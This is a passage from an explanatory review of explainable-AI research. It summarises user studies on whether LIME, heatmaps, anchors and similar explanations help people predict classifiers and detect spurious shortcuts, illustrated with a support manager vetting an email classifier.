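Clustering addresses rare flaws more directly. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a clustering method called spectral relevance analysis. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

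The method produces a heatmap for every image, showing which pixels mattered, then compares every pair of heatmaps and groups the similar ones. A person can look at an example from each group instead of reading hundreds of explanations, and a group that stands apart deserves particular attention. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) describes such outliers as likely signs of a spurious signal. The method is best known for revealing that a classifier recognised horses partly by photographers' watermarks.

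The advantage of grouping over submodular pick is that even a small group is represented among the explanations shown. If "Priya" drives ten predictions out of a thousand, her name has a low importance score, but those ten explanations resemble one another and differ from the rest. They could form a group, and the manager would then see one of them. This doesn't require heatmaps, since one could group the rows of the explanation matrix W instead.

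The ten emails might not form a group, however. If "Priya" usually appears alongside "refund" and "late", they may end up in a much larger cluster of refund complaints. *Ensuring medical AI safety* also notes that the method works only for flaws in a definite place in the image. That includes a watermark but not an overall tint.

The evidence also differs in kind from the experiments with agents. The watermarks show that specialists can find a real flaw this way, but not how often ordinary readers would find one or how many flaws the specialists missed.

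The result depends on settings someone must choose, including the number of groups. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026), which presents tools for this kind of analysis and repeats part of the 2019 study, suggests starting with an overview of several groupings, because different ones can be useful for different problems. The manager can't do that in ten minutes. Her supplier could do it and send her one explanation from each group, with the group's size, but she would have to trust the supplier not to leave out an embarrassing explanation.

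## What people learn from one, two, five or fifteen explanations

Choosing explanations well only helps if people learn something from each one. Researchers can measure this with a simulation test, in which people predict the classifier's outputs after seeing a few explanations and again after seeing a few more. Once the predictions stop improving, more explanations of the same kind are probably not worth showing.

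### One explanation, then a second

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the effect of just one or two explanations in their work on anchors, which are rules sufficient for a prediction. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One classifier predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and another whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The students looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the classifier's output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing two. Each student saw anchors for one classifier and LIME explanations for the other.

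The students answered only when they were very confident, and otherwise chose "I don't know". In the table, coverage is the percentage of cases they answered, and precision is the percentage of those answers that were correct.

| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: coverage | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 83.1 | 63.5 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 55.4 |
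| Two from LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 97.8 | 24.6 |
| Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 95.8 | 45.4 |

Seeing a second LIME explanation raised students' precision by 22 points for the income classifier and lowered it by 25 points for the rearrest classifier. Students who had seen two LIME explanations of the rearrest classifier were wrong more often than students who had seen none, even though both groups answered the same number of cases.

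Ribeiro and colleagues blame "unclear coverage", meaning that a LIME explanation doesn't show which other cases it applies to. A second explanation can make this worse if it gives the same feature a different weight, because the student can't tell which explanation applies to a new case. Simulated readers who applied LIME explanations to every case were right only 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the classifier.

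An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, so students could see when it didn't. The second anchor raised coverage by about 20 points for both classifiers, as expected if each rule covers some new cases. Students took 10 to 20 seconds per prediction with anchors and 24 to 38 seconds with LIME.

Whether these results favor anchors depends on how much it matters when students don't know the answer. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the share of all cases that students predicted correctly. After two explanations, this was about 71% with LIME and 54% with anchors for income, and 46% and 43% for rearrest. But for rearrest, students with LIME were also confidently wrong on 17% of all cases, compared with 2% for students with anchors. Somebody deciding whether to trust a classifier should probably worry more about confident mistakes than about not knowing.

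These figures are rough, because only about 13 students saw each type of explanation for each classifier. With so few explanations, the result also depends heavily on which ones people see. No group continued with predictions alone, so practice may account for some of the changes.

### Five, ten and fifteen explained images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used larger numbers and included that comparison group. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers, who each studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on seven new images without explanations. The workers did this three times, so they had studied five images before the first round of predictions, ten before the second and fifteen before the third. While predicting, they could look back at the latest five.

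Some workers saw only the images and predictions. Others also saw heatmaps from one of six feature attribution methods, and a control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching regions without using the classifier. Each worker saw only one type of display.

The researchers measure the benefit of explanations with a ratio called Utility-K:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}$$

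Here f(x) is the classifier's output on a new image x. The top line is the chance that a person who has studied K images with explanations predicts that output, and the bottom line is the same chance for a person who studied the images without explanations. A value of 1 means the explanations added nothing. (This K counts explained examples, so it corresponds to the budget B and not to explanation length.)

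The three tasks used different classifiers. The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, like the one in the LIME experiment. The leaf classifier distinguished two plant families that can't be told apart by leaf shape. The third was a standard network trained on ImageNet, and the researchers picked two animals it often confused, the kit fox and the red fox. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so people who simply named the animal would score 50%.

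The table shows the percentage of the classifier's outputs that people predicted correctly. GradCAM produces coarse heatmaps, while SmoothGrad produces finer ones by averaging over many slightly altered copies of the image.

| Task | Display | After 5 images | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | No explanations | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| | GradCAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
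| | SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Leaves | No explanations | 70.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| | GradCAM | 81.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| | SmoothGrad | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Foxes | No explanations | 58.8 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| | GradCAM | 54.4 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| | SmoothGrad | 50.3 | 55.0 | 61.4 |

On huskies, both the GradCAM group and the group without explanations improved between five and ten images, and the group without explanations improved slightly more. The GradCAM group then seems to level off. The gap between the two groups was 22 points after five images, 20 after ten and 21 after fifteen, with Utility-K values of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. So people got the whole benefit from the first five explanations. The later improvement probably came from practice or from easier test images.

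This result also fills a gap in the original husky experiment, which had no control group. Colin and colleagues used the same type of network and put different people in each group, and the explanations still made a large difference. They didn't test LIME, and the closest method they tested was occlusion, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. People who saw its heatmaps scored 71.0%, 75.7% and 78.1%.

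On leaves, SmoothGrad's advantage shrank from 13 points to 8 as people without explanations worked out part of the pattern. Explanations mainly saved time here, since people who studied five leaves with explanations did better than people who studied fifteen without.

Explanations that are harder to read may take longer to help. Saliency, the oldest of the six methods, marks individual pixels. On huskies, people who saw its heatmaps did no better than the plain-image group after five images, but were 10 points ahead after fifteen. Colin and colleagues suggest that when a classifier relies on something large, like a snowy background, Saliency breaks it up into scattered specks. On leaves, where the classifier seemed to use fine details such as veins, Saliency was among the best methods from the start. The number of explanations people need therefore depends on the method and the classifier.

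Small differences between these scores don't mean much, because each score comes from about 30 people making seven predictions and has a margin of error of at least 5 to 7 points. The scores also come from unusually careful people. The researchers dropped anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or a question whose answer was still on the screen, and the analysis covers only 723 of the 1,150 workers.

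### Why explanations didn't help with the foxes

None of the six methods helped people more than plain images did on the fox task. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image affects the classifier's output, but not which feature of that part matters. The two kinds of fox have similar ears, and a highlighted ear could matter because it is pointed or because it has a broad base.

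Heatmaps that scored higher on a standard test of faithfulness to the classifier were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. A heatmap's simplicity was only weakly related to better predictions. The best predictor of how much the heatmaps helped was how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The heatmaps helped less when those regions looked more alike.

That correlation is strong, but it comes from only three tasks, and the similarity of the animals wasn't the only difference between the fox task and the others. The researchers chose the foxes because the network made so many mistakes on them, and those mistakes may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from fifteen pictures. People who saw plain images didn't improve on the foxes either, scoring 58.8% after both five and fifteen images.

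One way to test the "where and what" account is to give people the missing "what". *CRAFT* (2022) presents a method that does this by showing concepts, which are groups of similar image parts that the classifier treats alike. *VisionLogic* (2025) introduces another concept method and repeats the three-session experiment with both. Its explanations did significantly better than CRAFT's on huskies and on a new task with otters and beavers. On the foxes, they did best of the concept methods tested, but their utility was only 0.98, so people would have done about as well with plain images. The concepts may still have been too vague, but it seems at least as likely that no short display can convey how this network tells the foxes apart.

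### Sixteen or twenty explained texts

The support manager will be reading text, and the results for text are worse. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on film reviews and on the same kind of income records that Ribeiro and colleagues used. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted those outputs again.

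Before seeing any explanations, people predicted about 70% of the outputs correctly in the forward test, so there was room to improve. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation on each kind of data and combined the forward and counterfactual test results. Only LIME on income records clearly helped, by 11 points with a margin of error of 9. If none of the ten combinations had any real effect, chance would still produce a result this strong about 13% of the time. On film reviews, LIME's estimated benefit was 1 point with a margin of error of nearly 10, so its true effect could be useful or harmful.

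Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned, because they couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a neural network's decisions about wine or mushrooms. People who had learned rules did significantly worse when they had to recall them than when they could read them, but people who had learned weights did not. Weights helped most for wine, where the pattern was close to a simple sum, and rules helped most for mushrooms. The manager can keep her explanations on the screen while she decides, so forgetting should be less of a problem for her.

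In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people much more help. In 90-minute sessions, 173 crowd workers studied classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. Each worker saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so they wouldn't forget what they had learned. For each review, they guessed the classifier's answer and then edited the text to make the classifier less confident, watching its output change as they typed. They made about 7.5 edits per review, so a typical worker saw the classifier's output on about 225 different texts.

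Even with explanations, workers guessed the classifiers' answers only slightly better than chance. One classifier was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and some workers saw those exact weights as highlights on the training reviews. They guessed 54.5% of its answers correctly, compared with 53.1% for workers who saw no explanations and the 50% expected from chance. The other classifier used BERT, an early language model from Google. Workers who saw LIME explanations of it guessed 56.4% of its answers correctly, slightly less than the 57.1% for workers without explanations.

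These percentages include all 30 guesses, even those people made before they had seen many explanations, so they would understate any improvement near the end. But they make a large improvement unlikely.

The problem is probably that these classifiers combine many small effects. Hase and Bansal describe a film review that began "A bittersweet film", which their model rated positive. LIME listed five words for it, each with a weight below 0.04, next to a constant of 0.91. A reader would conclude that no single word mattered much. But when the researchers replaced three of those words, the model's rating changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 people predicted this. Arora and colleagues point out a similar pattern in the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, where people could predict the output of a formula with two inputs but not one with eight.

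### Explanations that cover many cases at once

Arora and colleagues' editing task had a more encouraging result. They trained a linear model to imitate the BERT classifier, and showed some workers the 20 words that pushed it most strongly towards "fake" and the 20 that pushed it most strongly towards "genuine". During training, these workers also saw highlights based on the linear model's weights. They saw neither the word lists nor the highlights on the test reviews, but still reversed the classifier's answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for workers who had trained without explanations and 7.7% for those who had trained with LIME.

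The workers with the word lists were no better than the others at guessing the classifier's answers. They had learned what some of the words do, but not how the effects of all the words add up. That may be enough for the manager, who needs to know that "Priya" pushes emails towards "urgent" but doesn't need to predict where every email will go. A simulation test can therefore make explanations look less useful for her purpose than they are. The result also suggests she should ask her supplier for a list of the most influential words across all emails, which takes a minute to read and uses almost none of her budget.

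In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model to take about ten of a classifier's predictions and write a rule in ordinary English that covers a group of cases. They had 23 crowd workers predict how income classifiers would behave, before and after reading explanations.

| Explanation | Predictions that improved | Predictions that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a group of cases | 46% | 19% |
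| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| LIME | 15% | 38% |

In Menon and colleagues' study, people with LIME explanations changed their predictions for the worse more than twice as often as for the better. That contradicts Hase and Bansal, who found LIME helpful on data from the same income collection. Among other differences, Hase and Bansal tested trained undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics, while Menon and colleagues used crowd workers, who may have had trouble with numerical weights. Both studies had few participants, and neither is enough to conclude that LIME generally helps or harms people's understanding of such classifiers.

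Menon and colleagues report that the program that writes the sentences sometimes makes things up and handles numbers badly, so a reader may learn a clear rule that the classifier doesn't follow.

### People who learn quickly and people who don't learn

Individual scores can differ widely from the group average. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people predicted how a simulated AI would classify wiggly curves. Each person saw 20 highlighted curves and learned the AI's answer after each guess. In the group that saw fully correct highlights, the running average score was reliably above 50% by the seventh curve. This group averaged 69% on 20 further curves without feedback.

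Hardly anyone's learning matched that average. Fewer than half of the 51 people in the group did well on the test, and many of the others stayed close to guessing. Baer and colleagues don't know why. Six people in this group described only the highlights when asked what the AI used, so some may never have realised that they had to look at the curve underneath. A sentence on how to read an explanation might help them more than another ten explanations would.

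The experiment also shows that learning depends heavily on the explanations being right. For other groups, the researchers shifted the highlights so that each one only partly covered the decisive stretch. With 85% overlap, people averaged 62.5% on the test, and the study was too small to tell whether this was really worse than with full overlap. With 70% overlap, they averaged 54.4%, and none of the 50 people in the group scored above 75%. That group learned very little from twenty explanations, even though the AI followed a single simple rule.

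### How many the manager should read

People learned quickly from explanations when the classifier relied on one thing that was easy to see, such as snow. In that case, five explanations were about as good as fifteen. People learned little about classifiers that combined many weak clues, and nobody has shown that a few more explanations would have fixed this. At 22 seconds each, five explanations would take the manager less than two minutes, and fifteen would take five and a half. If the first five all point to the same odd word, she has probably learned the main thing she can learn from them. If each one lists different words with small weights, she shouldn't expect to understand the classifier after fifteen.

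However, if the flaw affects only 1% of her emails, fifteen random explanations will probably miss it. Her predictions could stop improving long before she sees the flaw, and she might conclude that she has seen enough explanations.

She can check her understanding with the method the researchers used. After reading some explanations, she could guess the classifier's answers on ten new emails in random order, five that it marked urgent and five routine. Random guessing would get nine or more right about 1% of the time. The even split keeps her from scoring well by answering "routine" every time. A good score would show that she can predict the classifier, but not that she has learned its reasons. If the classifier is usually right, she could predict its answers just by judging the emails herself.

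Better learning curves would need experiments that run well past twenty explanations, with people who know the subject and have something at stake. Using a language model as the reader, as *ConSim* (2025) does, would make it easy to compare five explanations with fifty. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such models can bypass the explanations, so their learning curves may be a poor guide to how people learn. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sensibly tests people on a subset of the same explanations to see how well people and models agree.

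## Whether readers find a flaw nobody told them about

The students in the husky experiment could reject the classifier as soon as they noticed the snow, because they knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. The support manager has a harder task because nobody has told her whether her classifier has a flaw or what kind to look for.

Much of the dispute about explanations depends on this difference. If the manager already suspects that the classifier reacts to her colleagues' names, she can test that by swapping names, without any explanations. Explanations would be most valuable for flaws she hasn't thought of, so a fair test must not give the flaw away, but some studies do. The instructions for the user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe a classifier that learned to associate snow with wolves, then ask people to find and remove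 similar flaws. That is reasonable in a study of repairing classifiers, but it can't show whether people would have looked for such flaws on their own.

### When every picture contains the flaw

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers, and most of them had some experience with machine learning. They judged classifiers that sorted dogs into ten breeds, not the bird-and-dog classifier that the researchers trained on images with sky and bamboo backgrounds. Participants saw four breeds at a time, each with a photograph, the predicted breed and a heatmap.

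The study had five conditions. Two used a working classifier, one of them on breeds it had never seen. The other three used a classifier with its last layer reset to random values, one trained on random labels, and one trained on images that gave each breed its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and blue sky for Chihuahuas. The table compares ratings of the working classifier with ratings of the one trained on breed-specific backgrounds, on a five-point scale where 5 is best.

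| Heatmap method | Sound classifier: median (average) | Background classifier: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.9) | 2 (2.4) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.8) | 2 (2.0) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.8) | 3 (3.1) |

People who saw the first two kinds of heatmap clearly preferred the sound classifier. Integrated Gradients heatmaps add up the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a black image to the real one. People who saw these rated the flawed classifier at least as highly as the sound one.

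Participants rejected the other three faulty versions more firmly. The median ratings of the classifier trained on random labels were 1, 2 and 1. But the reasons participants gave were mostly about wrong breed names and rarely about the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people judged mainly by the predictions.

That conclusion fits the background classifier less well. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so its predictions were probably mostly right and gave little warning. The heatmaps were the main clue, and the median rating was only 2 with two of the three methods. This is a fairly good result for explanations, but the conditions were favourable. Every photograph contained the flaw, and it is easy to see that a highlighted patch of sky isn't part of a dog. The study had no group that saw only predictions, so it can't show how much the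 heatmaps lowered the ratings.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether explanations help people detect flaws they haven't been told about. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds.

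The researchers checked whether a classifier relied on a signal by adding the signal to images the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called the classifier spurious if more than 85% of those images switched to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal tested.

They then compared heatmaps with a standard score for how alike two images look. They read scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used the score in three measures:

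- The known-signal measure uses images that contain the signal. It compares the spurious classifier's heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so a high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure uses images without the signal. It compares the heatmaps of the spurious and normal classifiers. A high score is bad, because a reader would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the same two classifiers on images with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because a reader might blame a normal classifier for using the signal.

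The table gives some of the scores for SmoothGrad.

| Measure | Tag on hand X-rays | Tag on dog photographs | Blur on hand X-rays | Blur on dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The heatmaps picked out the tag well when it was in the image, but they failed on the blur even though the researchers knew exactly where to look. Someone who sees a highlighted background also can't easily tell whether the classifier used the background's content or its sharpness.

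Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. The scores are weaker evidence for this than Adebayo and colleagues suggest, and weaker than tests with people. On their own scale, 0.39 is weak similarity, so the two classifiers' heatmaps looked rather different even on images without the tag. However, a reader with only one classifier can't see that difference, and two normal classifiers trained separately might differ just as much.

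### Readers with and without a warning

The 2022 study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers explicitly warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing.

The study tested two other kinds of explanation besides SmoothGrad heatmaps. TCAV scores how strongly a class depends on a concept defined in advance with example images, such as floppy ears. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected the classifier's performance on the image in question. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives all the median ratings.

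| Display | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less willing to recommend the spurious classifier, but they didn't reject it. Its median rating was 4 when people saw only predictions and 3 when they saw any of the three types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues mark all three decreases as statistically significant. They conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, which is true if "effective" means that people reject the classifier.

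The normal classifier's rating also fell to 3 with influence functions, so these explanations seem to have made people warier of any classifier. Its rating stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, which suggests that people had noticed something about the spurious classifier in particular.

A warning didn't change the median for people with heatmaps. It helped most with TCAV, where the spurious classifier's median fell to 2, perhaps because people who know about a signal know which concept score to check. However, a few people can move one of these medians by a whole point. People who had a warning but no explanations preferred the spurious classifier to the normal one.

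The explanations have helped the manager if a drop from 4 to 3 leads her to test the classifier further. But if she has to accept or reject it after ten minutes, she may well accept it despite her doubts.

### When none of the inputs contains the flaw

Reading more explanations won't help if none of the inputs contains the signal. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a reader can discover a hospital tag only by looking at an X-ray that has the tag and noticing that the heatmap highlights it, or by looking at X-rays without the tag and noticing something wrong with their heatmaps. She also has to look at explanations for the class that the tag favours.

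For LIME's explanations of text, only the first way is available, because the list can contain only words that occur in the email. Suppose the manager takes her sample from a month when Priya is on leave. None of the explanations can then list Priya's name, so the formula for random draws gives the manager a zero chance of seeing the flaw, however many she reads. A better procedure for choosing explanations can't help either, because none of them shows the flaw. But the classifier will start misjudging emails again when Priya returns. To see the flaw, the manager would need emails from other months, or emails she has altered herself.

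This condition is easy to miss in reports of success. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a classifier of emotions in speech that had learned to rely on a cough. Its explanations located the cough well, and the paper says they would expose the problem to a user who didn't know about it. But the researchers had added the cough to the recordings they explained, and a user whose recordings had no coughs could not have found the problem this way.

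Images sometimes allow the second way, because an image without the signal still contains the place where the signal usually appears. An exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a classifier to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of an automobile. On images without the square, the strongest point of a GradCAM heatmap still fell on that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. A reader who kept seeing an empty corner highlighted would probably become suspicious. But this square always appeared in the same place, and a cue that moved around would have no usual place for the heatmap to highlight when the cue was missing.

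### False alarms

Explanations can also make a sound classifier look bad. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of normal classifiers with a heatmap that highlights only the tag. For SmoothGrad on dog photographs with a tag, the similarity was 0.73 for normal classifiers and 0.76 for the spurious classifier, so the tag stood out about equally whether or not the classifier relied on it. TCAV, by contrast, didn't suggest that normal classifiers used the planted signals.

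Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied this problem in more detail by training classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless for prediction. The third had no watermarks.

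The first classifier did rely on the watermark. The chance that it ranked a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet with all five attribution methods, the watermarked area typically got about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, even for classifiers trained without watermarks. In a comparison of the first two classifiers, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which used no classifier, produced similar pictures.

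Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore re-examine well-known successes, including the horse classifier that relied on photographers' watermarks. A heatmap might have highlighted those watermarks even if the classifier hadn't relied on them. The classifier may still have been flawed, but a highlighted watermark is only a reason to investigate, for example by removing the watermark and running the classifier again.

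The problem may be smaller for LIME, which Clark and colleagues didn't test. Because LIME works by deleting words, a word the classifier ignores should get a weight close to zero. It might still appear at the bottom of a six-word list if little else affects the prediction, so the manager should check the size of the weights as well as the words.

### Training a program to read the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in response to the 2022 study that explanations may contain evidence of unknown flaws even if people can't see it. They also criticised the study's measures. In an example they constructed, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for perfect heatmaps.

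In the researchers' own method, a second program, the detector, predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious classifier or a normal one. The score is the detector's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

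On one set of shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate when given heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, even for images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to classes the signal had never marked. On the other set, its accuracy for such images was only 59% to 69%. Cardozo and colleagues note that the Integrated Gradients heatmaps for the first set contained no obvious sign a person could use.

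This shows that heatmaps of clean images can carry information about a hidden flaw, but it doesn't show that the manager could find an unknown one. The detector learned from labelled explanations of classifiers with the same planted signal, so somebody had to know about the signal in advance. A detector trained on squares might not recognise reliance on a hospital tag. The experiment also used toy images and no human readers. The result gives researchers a reason to look for better ways of displaying this information, but a buyer can't use it yet.

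### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) checked whether explanations of text classifiers point to a planted flaw. They added made-up words to film reviews and online comments so that the words determined the label. In the simplest version, one word was enough. In another, the word counted only if a second word also appeared. In the last, the order of two words decided the label. The classifiers learned these rules almost perfectly.

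The researchers then measured the percentage of planted words that ranked at the top of the explanation, counting only first place for one-word rules and the first two places for the others. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across three collections of texts. BERT and LSTM are two types of neural network. The gradient method scores a word by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's internal representation.

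| Method and classifier | One word | Word plus context | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, BERT | 98–100% | 59–88% | 71–78% |
| LIME, LSTM | 100% | 66–85% | 66–85% |
| Gradient, BERT | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| Gradient, LSTM | 37–100% | 50–54% | 51–56% |

LIME was very good at finding single words when it used enough altered copies of the text. With 100 copies instead of 3,000, it found the planted word in only 67% of the online comments for BERT. The gradient method was excellent for BERT but poor for LSTM, and averaging the same gradients in a different way cut BERT's scores to between 34% and 46%. If a supplier says only that the software "shows the important words", the manager therefore can't tell how reliably it finds them.

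If "Priya" alone makes the model more likely to label an email "urgent", these results suggest that LIME will list her name for an email that contains it. If the name matters only next to "invoice", LIME may list only one of the words, and even if it lists both, it won't show that they work together. But every test text contained the planted words, and nobody tested whether readers would notice them. A colleague's name might not stand out in a list the way a made-up word would.

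A computer can search for such words without a reader having to suspect them first. *UNMASK* (2026) includes a screening test that uses training examples in which a cue is present but the true label contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's label more often for these examples than when the cue is absent, it probably relies on the cue. The supplier could take emails that staff had labelled routine and compare how often the classifier marks them urgent with and without each name. If it wrongly marks 12 of 40 emails that mention Priya but only 24 of 800 that don't, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This test needs labelled emails and a list of candidate cues, but the manager doesn't have to read anything for it.

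Something similar is possible for images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up heatmap scores by image region over many images, and reports that the resulting tables reveal shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. But the regions have to match the flaw. Adebayo and colleagues tried dividing images into regions automatically, but this isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of cases and didn't work for stripes or blur.

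### Flaws that people see but don't mind

A reader may also see the flaw and not object to it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) had 59 people rate a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, that meant the AI was using the background, which has nothing to do with danger.

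Participants had been warned in an instruction video that overly similar images raise doubts about whether the AI will cope with new situations. They still rated the AI 55.0 out of 100 on average when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5 of the 59 participants preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred identical ones.

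Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question. They may have asked whether the background mattered for danger, rather than whether the AI used it, and ignored it after deciding it didn't matter. The task made this mistake more likely, because people rated how well the AI had done its job on one decision at a time and nobody asked them to look for flaws. A list of weighted words is more direct than five similar photographs, but the manager could still make the same mistake. She could skip "Priya" because names have nothing to do with urgency, which is why the name should worry her.

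Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested a model with a worse flaw. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile and the prediction, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates as well.

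People with the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least material did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Nobody described the model's rule fully correctly.

The added material was accurate, but the researchers had deliberately left out anything that showed which features the model used, so the displays did not explain the model as LIME's lists do. A list with race and gender at the top would probably have alarmed many more people. Suppliers might offer similar displays instead of explanations. If the manager receives a page of charts about an email, she should check whether any of them shows what would change the classifier's answer.

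## Whether people read the explanations they are given

A supplier can keep the number of explanations it shows within the budget B, but it can't make anyone read them. If the support manager opens ten explanations and only glances at each, she uses up her time without learning much. The estimate of 22 seconds per explanation comes from people who had to mark words, which they could hardly do without reading, but the manager won't be asked to mark anything.

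### How long people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and were surprised that many participants barely looked at them. The participants came from Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay. They read data about 15 Portuguese university students, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. After each prediction, they saw an AI's answer and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

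The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw how much each piece of data had influenced the answer, shown as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

People took a median of 5.9 seconds to make their final choice, and less than five seconds in 45% of cases. Those who saw highlights took 1.9 times as long as those who saw no explanation, those who saw bar charts 3.2 times as long, and those who saw text 4.0 times as long. Spillner and colleagues think much of this difference comes from how long each format takes to read. People spent only 54% as long on the AI's answer when it matched their own first choice.

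Spillner and colleagues ran two rounds, and in the second they hid an instruction in one explanation telling the reader to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow it. That figure probably overstates how many people failed to read the explanation. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well, and they had put it in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed. Some people may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. So the test mostly shows that people don't read an explanation closely when the answer seems obvious.

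Skimming didn't seem to hurt their results. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, presumably because people decided quickly when the case was easy. It is also reasonable to read less closely when the AI agrees. People were right 65.5% of the time on their own, but if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, an answer that both gave would have been right about 84% of the time.

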